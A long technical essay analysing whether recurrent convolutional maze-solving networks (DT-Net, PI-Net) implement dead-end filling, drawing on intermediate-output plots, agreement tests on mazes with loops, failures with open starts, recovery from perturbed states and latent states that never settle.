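Stronger pressure to finish early does not seem to help either. In a preliminary experiment, Bansal and colleagues penalised running time directly, using a loss whose weights increased with the iteration number. These networks solved more than 99% of their training mazes and 93.8% of 33×33 mazes, but no 59×59 mazes.

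Results on prefix sums were similar. Bansal and colleagues trained networks on 32-bit strings and tested them on 512-bit strings, a test that *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) still uses. Accuracy was 90% when they fixed n at zero, so that training scored the network at a random stopping time but always from a fresh start. It was 97% with random n and 96% without progressive loss. These differences may only reflect variation between runs, but random stopping times alone brought no visible gain.

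The progressive loss sped up the prefix-sum networks, which reached their best accuracy after about 240 iterations instead of 470. The effect was slight on 13×13 mazes, where finding a solution took an average of 22.1 iterations instead of 23.5.

The architecture and the 30-iteration limit may explain more. Convolutions make every rule local and parallel, whatever the loss, and the limit requires the rule to be fast. In a 9×9 maze, filling never has to remove a branch deeper than 46 cells, which takes about 19 iterations at full speed. Flooding from the start and then tracing the route back takes about 38 iterations on the longest possible route, and more than 30 whenever the route passes through 20 or more of the 25 rooms. The limit rules out this slowest version of flooding, but dead-end filling is not the only algorithm fast enough, because a network could flood from the start and the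 goal at the same time, which would halve the distance.

PI-Net's outputs on mazes with loops also resemble those of dead-end filling with some segments missing. If PI-Net was trained as Anil and colleagues describe, its training never rewarded good early answers, so the cause must be something it shares with DT-Net, such as the training mazes, the convolutions or recall. This evidence is weaker if the number of solver steps varied during training, as Knutson and colleagues write. A more direct test would be to train DT-Net with α = 0 and compare its outputs with those of dead-end filling on mazes with loops. Bansal and colleagues tested their α = 0 networks only on perfect mazes.

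## What the network's intermediate outputs show

A network could learn any of several algorithms from its training, but the images that the readout produces after each iteration give evidence of which one it uses. A researcher at FAR AI used these images to track how a network with DT-Net's design processed a maze, and concluded that it fills dead ends.

### Forty iterations on one maze

The researcher trained a new network on 9×9 mazes and ran it on a single 33×33 maze. A network that fills dead ends could finish a 9×9 maze within a few iterations, leaving few intermediate steps to observe. The larger maze has 577 open cells, and a signal travels only about 100 cells along the corridors in 40 iterations, so many of the images show the process half finished.

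The plots show the difference between the two scores that the readout gives each pixel. If z₁ is the score for "on the route" and z₀ the score for "off it", the network's probability that the pixel is on the route is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z₁ − z₀))).

A difference of 0 means 50%, a difference of 3 means 95%, and a difference of −3 means 5%. Positive values appear in yellow and negative ones in dark blue. The plots therefore show how far each pixel's score was from zero, which the black-and-white answer does not.

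From these images, the researcher inferred roughly this procedure:

1. Find the clear dead ends, which are open cells with walls on three of their four sides.
2. Mark the dead ends negative and the start and goal positive.
3. In each iteration, spread the marks along the corridors.
4. At a junction, wait until marks have arrived from all branches but one.
5. If those marks are all negative, mark the junction negative and continue into the last branch. If there is a positive one, mark the junction positive and continue.

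A dead end has seven black squares in the 3×3 block around it, not the eight the researcher guessed for step 1, because the dead end and its one open neighbour are both white. Every other open cell has at least two open neighbours, so its block has at most six black squares. Counting black squares is therefore enough to find the dead ends in an untouched maze.

Step 4 never gets stuck in a perfect maze. The unmarked cells are part of a tree, so they form one or more smaller trees. Each of these has a cell with at most one unmarked neighbour, and that cell can be marked next.

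The researcher wrote this description before finding on Wikipedia that it resembled a known algorithm, dead-end filling. That order counts in the description's favour, because someone who starts with a named algorithm may read it into ambiguous images. The description differs slightly from the textbook algorithm.

### Two marks instead of one

Plain dead-end filling only closes cells, whereas the procedure inferred from the plots also confirms route cells, working inward from the start and goal. On the perfect maze of the earlier worked example, with the start at A and the goal at I, it marks the rooms as follows:

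| After round | A (start) | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I (goal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | | | | | − | − | | + |
| 2 | + | | − | − | | − | − | + | + |
| 3 | + | + | − | − | + | − | − | + | + |

The negative marks appear in the same rounds in which plain filling closes those rooms. The positive marks take extra time. In an unbranched corridor of N cells with the start and goal at its ends, they need about N/2 rounds to meet.

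Taken literally, step 5 can also give a wrong answer. Suppose the start and goal are both next to the same junction, and a blind branch five cells long leaves the junction on a third side. Both positive marks reach the junction well before the negative mark from the far end of the branch does. Only one branch is still undecided, so the junction turns positive and sends a positive mark into the blind branch.

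The fix is for a junction to pass on a positive mark only when exactly one has arrived. If two have arrived, the start and goal both lie along the branches the marks came from, so the remaining branch cannot be part of the route and should receive a negative mark.

A goal in the middle of a corridor causes the same problem, because a positive mark spreading both ways from it would enter the side that leads nowhere. Knutson and colleagues say that the start was always at a dead end in the training mazes, but they mention no such rule for the goal. Many training mazes probably had goals in mid-corridor, and a network following the five steps exactly would have failed on them. A well-trained network must be doing something else, perhaps plain filling or the repaired version, in which the goal waits like a junction and counts its own positive mark. The researcher offered the steps only as a rough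 description.

Plots of a junction where a deep side branch leaves the route could distinguish these versions. Under plain filling, the branch turns blue from its tip towards the junction. Under the repaired version, it turns blue from both ends once positive marks have reached the junction from both sides. Under the literal version, part of the branch turns yellow.

A second description of such a network matches plain filling exactly. A group training small transformers to solve mazes wrote that a recurrent convolutional network trained on maze images seems to work by "back-filling": at each step, it discards every node with only one remaining neighbour, except the start and goal. This account includes no positive marks. The group mentioned back-filling as a reason to look for similar behaviour in transformers and reported no measurements. Its leader later co-wrote the paper by Knutson and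 colleagues, so the two sources are not entirely independent.

Knutson and colleagues compare only final outputs. For the stronger claim that the steps also match, they cite in a footnote *Algorithm Design for Learned Algorithms*, a 2023 paper by Schwarzschild, McLeish and others, which they say provides "some evidence". They don't describe that evidence, so the footnote alone adds little support.

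### What each version predicts for a loop

In a maze with a loop, step 4 can wait forever. Suppose the worked example still has its goal at I, but the wall between G and H is open, which creates the ring E-D-G-H. F turns negative, then C, and then B turns positive on the marks from A and C. E now has a mark from B but none from D or H. H has a mark from I but none from E or G. D and G have no marks. Each room in the ring is waiting for a mark from another room in the ring, so all four stay unmarked.

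Plain filling also leaves these four rooms open, so it outputs them as white. The version with two marks has no rule for unmarked cells. If they default to white, its output matches that of plain filling. If they default to black, the route breaks off after B and resumes just before I. DT-Net leaves loops white, so if it uses two marks, unmarked cells must default to white.

The plots might still show a difference. With two marks, the confirmed cells on either side of the ring should have clearly positive scores, while the scores of cells in the ring should stay near their starting value. Plain filling treats all of these cells alike. The FAR AI experiment doesn't test this because its only maze had no loops.

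When a maze has a ring away from the route, plain filling and the repaired version give different final outputs, so they can be told apart without intermediate outputs. Suppose the goal is at C, so that the route is A-B-C and the passage from B to E leads only to the ring. Plain filling leaves this passage open. In the repaired version, B receives positive marks from both A and C and sends a negative mark into the passage, which closes it and leaves the ring detached from the route. DT-Net's 98.8% agreement with dead-end filling supports the plain version, assuming that the test mazes included many such rings.

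### What the pictures leave open

Almost any accurate solver would produce blue that spreads from the tips of blind corridors, so this pattern is weak evidence of dead-end filling. After K iterations, an output pixel can depend only on input within 5K + 4 pixels. The network can rule out cells near the tip of a branch early, because the tip soon comes into range, but it can't rule out cells near the junction until the whole branch is in range.

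The same goes for the yellow marks. If the start is at a dead end, the corridor from it to the first junction or the goal must be on the route, regardless of the rest of the maze. Any network that always output the most likely answer based on the part of the maze within range would also show yellow spreading from the start and blue from the dead ends, whatever method it used.

The speed of the spread is more informative than its direction. A 7×7 block of cells contains a 4×4 lattice of rooms, and a corridor that winds through all 16 rooms is 31 cells long. If the corridor's mouth is at a corner of the block, the entire block is within range of the mouth after two iterations. In a straight corridor of 31 cells, the tip comes within range of the mouth only after twelve iterations. Filling has to follow the corridor, so it should take about twelve iterations in both cases. It would be evidence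 against filling if the winding corridor turned blue much sooner than the straight one. The FAR AI post reports no such timings.

Similar images in Schwarzschild's earlier dissertation led to a different conclusion. They plot a network's confidence, at successive iterations, that each pixel belongs to the best path. The network had learned to solve small mazes in six iterations. The caption presents the images as a sign that the model can "think sequentially about mazes", without naming an algorithm, which is a safer but much less specific conclusion.

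The latent state can also keep changing while the answer read out from it stays the same. Knutson and colleagues tracked DT-Net's state from iteration 3,001 to iteration 3,400 on 100 mazes of 59×59 cells. On 98 of them, the state ended up alternating between two points instead of settling at one. DT-Net still solves mazes of this size correctly, and a plot of its answers would show no change over these iterations.

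The intermediate outputs also come from only one maze and one trained network. That network is not the published one that Knutson and colleagues tested, so the evidence about final outputs comes from a different set of weights. Both sets of evidence point to dead-end filling, which suggests that the design tends to learn it. But training runs of this design vary in how well they succeed, so two runs may learn different algorithms.

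### Experiments that would test the steps

The simplest improvement would be to replace the visual impression with a count over many mazes. For each cell x off the route, let r(x) be the round in which plain filling closes x, and let τ(x) be the iteration after which the network's score difference at x stays negative. Filling predicts that τ rises with r, and that

τ(y) ≤ τ(x) whenever y lies beyond x on the same branch.

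The reference order allows ties because the network can fill more than one cell per iteration. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) computes an order of this kind for masked diffusion models, which solve mazes by filling in hidden parts of the answer over several steps. The order depends only on the maze, so it is available before the model starts. Other accurate solvers would also darken the branch tips first, so the test should include winding and straight branches of equal length.

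Another test would run the network on two copies of a maze that differ by one wall. In the original, that wall separates the tip of a long blind branch from the route, and removing it in the copy makes the branch part of a loop. Plain filling erases the branch in the original but keeps it in the copy. Subtracting one run's latent state from the other's at each iteration would show how far the effect of the wall has travelled. If the network fills dead ends, the difference should move down the branch from the tip to the junction at no more than about two and a half cells per iteration. A difference that spread mainly in straight lines through the walls would suggest a different method.

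Changing the latent state directly would be a stronger test. Once the network has solved a perfect maze, a researcher could overwrite the state's 512 numbers for one route cell with those of a closed cell, and repeat this after every iteration because networks with recall tend to repair a damaged state. If the network uses plain filling, the break creates a dead end on each side, and the route should disappear in both directions until only the start and goal are left. If it uses two marks, the other route cells already have their positive marks and should stay white. Holding the tip of a blind branch open should keep the whole branch open under plain filling, as if the tip were another goal.

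None of these tests would show which of the 128 channels hold the record of closed cells, or which weights update it, and the FAR AI post doesn't identify any. The Alignment Forum post *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* shows one way to test a guess about a single channel, using a different network that steers a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. Channel 121 of that network seemed to push the mouse upwards. If so, setting the channel to zero should help when the cheese is in the bottom right corner, since the mouse then rarely needs to go up. In 1,000 such mazes, the mouse found the cheese 40% of the time before the change and 52% after it.

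FAR AI's research later turned to Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) identifies the channels that store a Sokoban network's plans and the weights that extend them. The equivalent finding for DT-Net would be a small set of channels that, when set to zero, make the filled corridors turn white again while the walls stay black. If zeroing the channels ruined the whole answer, this would prove little, because damage to any important channel could do the same after dozens of passes through the same block.

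## Testing the network against the algorithm on mazes with loops

The FAR AI images show how one network processed one maze, which had no loops. Knutson and colleagues compared the published DT-Net's final outputs with those of dead-end filling on about 143,000 mazes, which varied in size and amount of percolation. The first version of their paper, from October 2024, noted only that loops stay in DT-Net's output, as they do after dead-end filling. The version published at AAAI, an AI conference, in March 2026 adds the comparison.

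### What different procedures do with a loop

All correct solvers agree on perfect mazes, but a single loop separates them. Take the 3×3 example with the wall between G and H removed and the start at A:

```
A───B───C
    │   │
D───E   F
│   │
G───H───I
```

| Procedure | Output with the goal at I | Output with the goal at C |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | A-B-E-H-I | A-B-C |
| Right hand on the wall, crossing out stretches covered in both directions | A-B-E-D-G-H-I | A-B-C and the detached ring E-D-G-H |
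| Keep the cells on every route | A-B-E and H-I, with a gap between E and H | A-B-C |
| Keep the cells on at least one route | A-B-E-H-I and the detour through D and G | A-B-C |
| Dead-end filling | A-B-E-H-I and the detour through D and G | A-B-C, the ring and the passage from B to E |

Each procedure gives a different pair of outputs. The wall follower's result also depends on which hand it keeps on the wall. With the goal at C, a right-handed walker covers the passage between B and E in both directions but goes around the ring only once, so crossing out removes the passage and leaves the ring. A left-handed walker goes straight from B to C. Only breadth-first search is guaranteed to find a shortest route in any maze, but the other procedures can be identified by their errors.

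### How percolation creates loops

The maze software starts with a perfect maze from the depth-first generator, then opens each remaining wall independently with probability p. The maze stays perfect at p = 0 and has no walls between rooms at p = 1.

On a k×k lattice, (k − 1)² walls can open, and each open wall adds one loop, so a maze has p(k − 1)² loops on average. The table gives the share of mazes without loops for more sizes and values of p, using the earlier formula (1 − p)^((k − 1)²).

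| Maze size | Walls that can open | p = 0.001 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.04 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 | 16 | 98% | 85% | 52% | 19% | 3% |
| 19×19 | 81 | 92% | 44% | 4% | 0.02% | under 0.01% |
| 59×59 | 841 | 43% | 0.02% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 99×99 | 2,401 | 9% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The effect of a given p depends heavily on maze size. At p = 0.01, a 9×9 maze has 0.16 loops on average, and a 99×99 maze has 24. The percentages in the table are also the success rates of dead-end filling and of any network that emulates it.

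Starting at dead ends slightly complicates the prediction, because opening walls removes dead ends. Away from the border, a dead-end room has three closed sides, so it remains a dead end with probability (1 − p)³, which is 97% at p = 0.01, 73% at p = 0.1 and 13% at p = 0.5. At p = 1 there are no dead ends. Ivanitskiy, Sandoval and colleagues (2025) warn in *maze-dataset*, the paper that describes the software, that a maze with loops may therefore have no valid start or goal if these must be at dead ends. According to the documentation in maze-dataset's *maze_dataset.dataset.maze_dataset_config*, the generator then stops with an error by default, but users can set it to leave out such mazes and return fewer than requested.

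Requiring the start to be a dead end removes mainly mazes with loops, because a perfect maze always has at least two dead ends. A test set with dead-end starts therefore has a slightly higher share of loop-free mazes than in the table. The difference is negligible at small p, but at large p the remaining mazes are not typical of mazes generated at that p.

### DT-Net's accuracy

Knutson and colleagues ran DT-Net for 30 iterations on mazes with increasing percolation p, and its accuracy dropped rapidly as soon as p rose above zero. In the 2024 version of their paper, the curve covers values of p up to about 0.04. They state in the caption that the network failed on every maze with a loop because it always included the loops in its answer. In that case, its accuracy can be no higher than the share of loop-free mazes. If it solved all of those, its accuracy should match the formula, apart from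 sampling noise.

How closely the measured curve fits the formula depends on the size of the mazes, which the paper does not give for this experiment. The mazes were probably small, because DT-Net's outputs did not change after iteration 30. A signal can travel about 75 cells along the corridors in 30 iterations, which is enough for any 9×9 maze but not for the deep side branches of a large one. A rapid drop in accuracy is consistent with either a small or a large size. For 9×9 mazes, the formula predicts an accuracy of 88% at p = 0.008, 68% at p = 0.024 and 52% at p = 0.04, and for 19×19 mazes it predicts 52%, 14% and 4%.

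The rule for scoring answers also changed between versions. The 2024 version required an answer to match the stored solution exactly, which would have penalised a network for taking the other side of a ring even if both sides were equally short. The published version accepts any shortest route. DT-Net's failures count as failures under both rules, because an answer that contains a whole ring does not show a single route.

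Running the network beyond 30 iterations did not improve its accuracy, as expected if it fills dead ends. But any procedure whose output had stopped changing at a wrong answer would show the same result, so this only rules out a search that was still making progress.

The accuracy curve is also limited as evidence. It rules out breadth-first search, which would have stayed at 100%. But a network that solved perfect mazes and produced nonsense on all others would have the same curve as dead-end filling, and neural networks often fail on unfamiliar inputs. DT-Net's failures are informative because its wrong answers have a consistent form.

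Knutson and colleagues also trained IT-Net, a simpler implicit network than PI-Net, only on perfect mazes. It solved mazes with loops better than the other networks they trained in the same way, so the training mazes alone do not explain why DT-Net keeps loops.

### Agreement on 143,000 mazes

To test the resemblance, Knutson and colleagues implemented dead-end filling and ran it on the same mazes as DT-Net, all of which started at a dead end. They counted a match only if the two output pictures were identical. DT-Net matched the algorithm on 98.8% of the mazes and differed on about 1,700. The researchers had already noticed the loops in DT-Net's output, so they used the large test set to check a hypothesis they had formed beforehand.

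With so many mazes, the sampling error is less than a tenth of a percentage point. The mix of mazes matters much more. On loop-free mazes, a match shows only that DT-Net found the route, which any correct solver would do. The paper does not give the share of test mazes that had loops, but the overall figure sets a lower limit on the agreement for those mazes. Let f be the loop-free share. Even if every mismatch occurred on a maze with a loop, the agreement on mazes with loops would be

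1 − 0.012 / (1 − f).

| Loop-free share of the test mazes | Lowest possible agreement on mazes with loops |
|---|---|
| 10% | 98.7% |
| 50% | 97.6% |
| 75% | 95.2% |
| 90% | 88.0% |
| 95% | 76.0% |

The figure is informative unless almost all of the mazes were free of loops, which is unlikely. Even if every maze had been 9×9 and p had ranged evenly from 0 to only 0.04, about 26% of the mazes would have had loops, and DT-Net would have matched the algorithm on at least 95% of those. The actual test included larger mazes, where loops are far more common at the same p.

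In another experiment, Knutson and colleagues used 1,000 mazes for each combination of size and percolation (p), and the total of 143,000 mazes here would fit a grid of 11 by 13 such combinations. If they used such a grid, probably only one of the 11 or 13 values of p was zero, and most of the mazes may well have had loops.

To see how much the matches on wrong answers count, suppose a rival algorithm treated each ring on the route at random, keeping both sides, only the first or only the second with equal probability. It would match dead-end filling on a third of the mazes with one ring on the route. On a maze with eight separate rings on the route, its chance of matching would be 1 in 6,561. A real rival would not choose at random, but to match DT-Net's record it would have to keep both sides of nearly every ring on the route, and also keep the rings that no route enters.

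Among mazes with loops, those with low percolation test the network best, because they have a few loops among many dead ends and the network has to erase some corridors and keep others. In a large maze, the average room has about 2(1 + p) open neighbours, which is two at p = 0, three at p = 0.5 and four at p = 1. At high percolation there are few dead ends to fill, so the residue is almost the whole maze, and a network that copied the white cells of its input would come close to the correct residue. Knutson and colleagues broke the results down by size and percolation and found near-perfect agreement for DT-Net, so the most open mazes are unlikely to account for the result.

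The 1,700 mismatches could be stray pixels or cases where DT-Net treated a loop differently than the algorithm did, and the paper does not separate the two. In the tests of maze size, DT-Net made no errors on perfect mazes with dead-end starts, so most of the mismatches probably involve loops. The 98.8% figure applies only to dead-end starts. From other starts, DT-Net fails on many perfect mazes that dead-end filling would solve.

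### PI-Net's near matches

PI-Net's accuracy falls with percolation almost exactly as DT-Net's does, but its outputs are rarely identical to those of dead-end filling. In 2024, Knutson and colleagues described both networks as always including loops in their answers. The published version more precisely describes PI-Net's outputs as usually looking much like the residue, but missing some of the white segments in mazes that are large or have many loops.

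Part of the low agreement comes from the all-or-nothing criterion. If each loop had an independent 10% chance of losing a segment, PI-Net would match the algorithm on 90% of mazes with one loop but only 8% of those with 24. Counting the share of cells on which the two pictures agree would distinguish near misses from real differences, but Knutson and colleagues judged the resemblance by eye. Maze size also lowers agreement, even without loops, because PI-Net makes errors on perfect mazes larger than 59×59, which dead-end filling always solves.

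The missing segments are still a problem for the claim that PI-Net fills dead ends. If one side of a plain ring had a gap, dead-end filling would remove the rest of that side and leave only the route along the other. PI-Net settles with the gap still in place, so its output is not a possible end state of the algorithm. It may fill dead ends imperfectly, or its readout may wrongly mark a few cells as filled when they are still open in the latent state. It may also use a different procedure that happens to keep most loops.

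### Other procedures that would fit

The 98.8% agreement makes it unlikely that DT-Net keeps only the cells on at least one route. That procedure gives the same answer as dead-end filling when the ring is part of a route, but it erases rings that no route uses. Such rings are common even in very small mazes. In the 3×3 example, there are 77 ways to open one of the four remaining walls, start at a dead end and put the goal in a room that is not adjacent to the start. In 15 of them, no route uses the ring. If the proportion were similar in the test set, a network that kept only cells on at least one route would have more than 1.2% mismatches unless about 6% of the mazes or fewer had loops. The agreement also counts against the repaired version of the two-mark procedure for the same reason, since it detaches a ring away from the route.

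Final outputs cannot rule out every alternative, because at least one procedure leaves exactly the same residue without filling anything:

1. Send signals from the start and the goal along every open corridor.
2. At each cell, pass a signal on in every direction except the one it came from.
3. Keep the start, the goal and every cell that receives signals from at least two neighbours.

On a perfect maze, each cell on the route between the start and goal receives signals from both sides, while a cell in a side branch receives them only from the direction of the route. A loop, however, sends signals back. If the goal in the example is at C, signals enter the ring at E, travel around it in both directions and return through the passage to B. Every cell of the ring and the passage then receives signals from two neighbours. F and I each receive signals from only one neighbour, so they are dropped.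 In any maze where a route joins the start and goal, signals reach every cell of a loop from two sides and return along the corridors that lead to it, but none return from a blind branch.

A convolutional network could carry out this procedure too. The procedure needs four bits per cell, one for each neighbour that may have sent a signal. On 9×9 perfect mazes, it finishes within DT-Net's training limit of 30 iterations.

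Its intermediate outputs would differ from those of dead-end filling. On a perfect maze, the signals from the start and goal first meet in the middle of the route, so the confirmed cells would appear there and spread towards both ends. Cells in blind branches would never be confirmed, and the tips of those branches would not be marked before the rest. The FAR AI plots show only one maze, but in that maze the marks spread from the ends of the route and from the dead ends, which favours dead-end filling over this alternative.

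## Where the network departs from dead-end filling

DT-Net's 98.8% agreement with dead-end filling holds only for mazes that start at a dead end. When the start has several open neighbours, the algorithm still solves every perfect maze, but the network fails on many of them. The network's latent state can also recover from damage that textbook filling cannot repair in its record of closed cells, and on most mazes the latent state keeps changing long after the answer is complete.

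### Starts with several open neighbours

Filling never closes the start, however many open neighbours it has. Take the perfect maze from the earlier worked example:

```
A───B───C
    │   │
D───E   F
│   │
G   H───I
```

When the start is at B and the goal is at I, cells A, F and G close in the first round and C and D close in the second, which leaves the route B-E-H-I. B started with three open neighbours, but that did not affect the result.

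Knutson and colleagues tested both networks on mazes of this kind by drawing the start at random from all rooms except the goal and its neighbours. On 9×9 mazes, accuracy fell from 100% to 72% for DT-Net and to 94% for PI-Net. They used 100 mazes per size, so DT-Net's true accuracy could be from about 62% to 80%, but the gap between the two networks is too large to be due to chance.

These averages understate the problem, because a random start is sometimes a dead end. Every perfect maze has at least two dead ends, which is 8% of the rooms at this size. If DT-Net solved all the mazes that started at a dead end, it solved at most about 70% of the others. Accuracy drops further with each additional neighbour of the start.

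The failure rate stays about the same as the mazes get larger, which suggests that the fault lies at the start of the maze. A 99×99 maze has a hundred times as many rooms as a 9×9 maze, so a fault that could occur at any junction would cause far more failures there. Many of the mistakes in the examples that Knutson and colleagues print are in or right next to the start cell, which supports this explanation. But the researchers found no consistent pattern. Some answers are only one or two pixels off, while others lack large parts of the route.

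The training data may explain these failures, though this is conjecture. If every training maze started at a dead end, the start's only open neighbour was always on the route. A network could have learned that any open cell beside the start belongs to the route. This shortcut mislabels one cell when the start has two open neighbours and three when it has four, which would explain where the errors occur and the decline with each extra neighbour.

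A different shortcut would explain the missing stretches of route. The network may recognise the start only as a green square with walls on three sides, and may fill an open start like any other cell. In the example, B becomes a dead end once A and C have closed. Without its exemption as the start, B would close too, followed by E and H. This does not fully explain the failures, because filling would continue until the entire route was erased, and the failed answers often keep some of it.

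Neither shortcut explains the smallest errors. A rule that misjudged whole cells would get pixels wrong in groups of four. If some answers are wrong by a single pixel, the network's score for that pixel probably fell just on the wrong side of the threshold.

Swapping the green and red squares that mark the start and goal would test whether open starts cause DT-Net's failures. If a maze that DT-Net fails has an open start and a goal at a dead end, the swap leaves the route and the residue unchanged, because filling treats the two ends alike. But the maze now starts at a dead end, as in training. If the open start caused the failure, DT-Net should solve the swapped maze, provided that its training included goals with several open neighbours. Knutson and colleagues do not report such a test.

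Knutson and colleagues conclude from DT-Net's failures on open starts that it has learned dead-end filling only approximately. The failures are clear evidence against an exact match, but they do not show that the network uses another method in the rest of the maze, because a program can fill dead ends correctly and still misidentify the start. One could test this by checking whether the side branches far from the start have closed in the failed answers. PI-Net matches dead-end filling much less closely than DT-Net on mazes with loops but handles open starts better, so the two kinds of mismatch probably have different causes.

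### Recovery from a damaged state

In textbook dead-end filling, a closed cell never reopens. Bansal and colleagues tried three disturbances on 13×13 mazes: swapping latent states, as described earlier, adding random noise with a standard deviation of one after the first iteration, and replacing the state with zeros. The table gives the average number of iterations to a solution, with the best accuracy in brackets.

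| Network | Undisturbed | Noise | Zeros | Swapped state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recall | 27.7 (87%) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No recall, progressive loss | 16.9 (95%) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Recall | 23.5 (100%) | 35.7 (100%) | 35.0 (96%) | 33.9 (97%) |
| Recall, progressive loss | 22.1 (100%) | 25.1 (100%) | 22.5 (100%) | 28.8 (100%) |

The networks without recall had to fail when the state was zeroed or swapped, because the state was their only record of the maze. For the networks with recall, some of the three disturbances are better evidence against textbook dead-end filling than others.

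Zeroing the network's state provides the weakest evidence that it departs from dead-end filling. If a state of zeros means that every cell is open, zeroing restarts the algorithm, and textbook filling would recover too. The times for the network with progressive loss fit this reading, since it needed 22.5 iterations after zeroing and 22.1 when undisturbed. The paper is inconsistent about when the zeroing took place. According to the main text, it was after 50 iterations, when the network had already solved the maze, but according to the table's description, it was at the first iteration.

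The swapped state is much stronger evidence because it contains the other maze's closed cells, some of which lie on the route through the current maze. The network trained with progressive loss reopened every closed cell on the route, and took about seven iterations longer than on an undisturbed maze. The solution times are all below 50, so they must count from the swap at iteration 50.

Bansal and colleagues also moved the goal two steps closer to the start after the network had solved the maze. Networks with recall corrected their answer within a few iterations. Textbook filling could do this too, because the old goal would no longer be exempt from filling. It would close as a dead end, followed by the cells between it and the new goal. Moving the goal into a branch that the network had already filled would be a harder test, because the network would have to reopen that branch.

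A rule that fills dead ends and also recovers from a swap needs more than the simplest change to the textbook rule, which is to ignore whether a cell was open before. With that change, a white cell would be open in the next round whenever at least two of its neighbours were open. But if the swapped state has closed two adjacent cells in the middle of the route, each has only one open neighbour. Both therefore stay closed, and filling then erases the rest of the route from the gap outward.

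A rule that stores directions can recover. It keeps a signal for each pair of neighbouring white cells, one in each direction, and recomputes all of them in every round:

- The signal from x to y is on if x is the start or goal, or if x receives a signal from any neighbour other than y. Otherwise it is off.
- A cell is open if it is the start or goal, or if it receives signals from at least two neighbours.

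The previous section described a procedure that leaves the same residue as dead-end filling. These are the signals from that procedure, except that each one stays on only while something supports it.

The signal from the tip of a blind corridor towards the rest of the maze switches off in the first round, whatever the state was before, because the tip has no other neighbour to receive a signal from. The next cell's signal switches off one round later, and so on up to the junction. Signals from the start and goal are always on, and they switch on every signal that leads away from them, including those around a loop. In a connected maze, the rule therefore reaches the same final state from any initial state, and the open cells are the ones that dead-end filling leaves unfilled.

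If all the signals are on initially, cells close from the tips inward in the same order as in textbook filling. So even if the network used this rule, its outputs on an undisturbed maze could look exactly like dead-end filling. After a swap, the signals from the start and goal may have to travel along the route again, which takes extra time. This fits the slower recovery from swapped states, but it does not show that DT-Net uses these signals.

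Recovery therefore rules out the textbook rule, which keeps a permanent record, but not a self-correcting form of dead-end filling. A swap on a maze with loops would be a useful further test, because the signal rule always restores the whole residue, including loops, while a rule with several possible end states might leave a loop broken or erase it.

Networks with recall recovered from nearly every disturbance even when trained without the progressive loss, so recovery doesn't require it. The progressive loss mainly made recovery faster, cutting the time after added noise from 35.7 iterations to 25.1.

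### States that never settle

Textbook filling stops when a round changes nothing. DT-Net's output also stops changing, but its latent state usually doesn't, as the 59×59 mazes mentioned earlier showed. Knutson and colleagues examined the same 400 late iterations on mazes of other sizes, all perfect and with dead-end starts. They measured the residual, which is the distance between one state and the next:

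r_j = ‖u_{j+1} − u_j‖.

At a fixed point, the residual is zero. On some mazes, the residual levelled off at a positive value, and on others it kept rising and falling. To see why, the researchers projected the states onto the three directions in which they varied most. In one example, the state jumped back and forth between two points, so the residual was always the distance between them. In another, it jumped between two separate loops while also moving around them. The network solved both mazes.

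To count these patterns across hundreds of mazes, the researchers treated each run's 400 states as a cloud of points and computed its Betti numbers, which describe its shape. B₀ is the number of separate pieces, and B₁ is the number of rings around a hole. A single point has B₀ = 1 and B₁ = 0, while a circle has B₀ = 1 and B₁ = 1.

To find the shape of a cloud of points, the method joins all points that lie within a distance ε of each other and gradually increases ε. Each distinct point starts as its own piece. As ε grows, pieces merge, rings appear and fill in, and eventually only one piece remains. The method keeps only features that last over a wide enough range of ε, so small jitter around a fixed point does not count as a ring or an extra piece.

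The table shows the number of mazes out of 100 with each pattern.

| Network and pattern | B₀, B₁ | 9×9 | 19×19 | 29×29 | 39×39 | 49×49 | 59×59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DT-Net, one point | 1, 0 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DT-Net, one loop | 1, 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DT-Net, two points | 2, 0 | 79 | 88 | 95 | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| DT-Net, two pieces, one with a loop | 2, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
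| DT-Net, two loops | 2, 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| PI-Net, one point | 1, 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

DT-Net reached a fixed point on only 15 of the 600 mazes, all the same size as its training mazes. On 558, its states formed two separate points. Betti numbers do not depend on the order of the states, so these counts alone cannot distinguish constant alternation between two points from a single jump from one to the other. The residual plots show constant alternation in the examples, and a network whose next state depends only on its current one could not stay at a point for many iterations and then leave it, except through rounding errors or slow drift.

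PI-Net always reached a fixed point, partly because its solver can also find fixed points that repeatedly applying the block would move away from.

Settling brought no visible gain in accuracy, since DT-Net solved large mazes more reliably than PI-Net did.

### How the answer can stand still while the state moves

For example, suppose the state has only two numbers, a and b, and the readout uses only a. If each iteration keeps a at its final value and replaces b with 1 − b, b might alternate between 0.2 and 0.8. The output never changes, but the residual stays at 0.6.

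DT-Net's state has 128 numbers at each pixel, which leaves far more room for such movement. Some changes in the state may not affect the two output scores, and others may change the scores without changing which one is higher. Training evaluates only the output, so it doesn't favour one state over another if both give the right picture.

The state's movement is weak evidence against dead-end filling, because the network could keep a stable record of closed cells in some channels while others alternate.

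The movement matters for deciding when to stop. A common rule for networks of this kind is to end the run when the residual falls below a set threshold. With a two-point cycle, the residual may never fall that far, so the network would keep running after it had solved the maze. Comparing each state with the one two iterations earlier would detect a two-point cycle, but not movement around a pair of loops. Stopping when the output no longer changes would handle both kinds of movement, but it could end a run too soon if the network was still moving information through its state without changing any pixel.

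Averaging the old and new states at each iteration might also help. In the example, the average of 0.2 and 0.8 is 0.5, a fixed point of the rule b → 1 − b that repeated application of the rule never reached. DT-Net may likewise have fixed points that its ordinary iterations miss.

### From fixed points to path independence

Bansal and colleagues believed that their networks converged to fixed points. With recall, the state changed less and less as the iterations went on, even when the input was random noise instead of a maze. They concluded that their networks needed no stopping rule, since a user could choose a large number of iterations in advance without losing accuracy.

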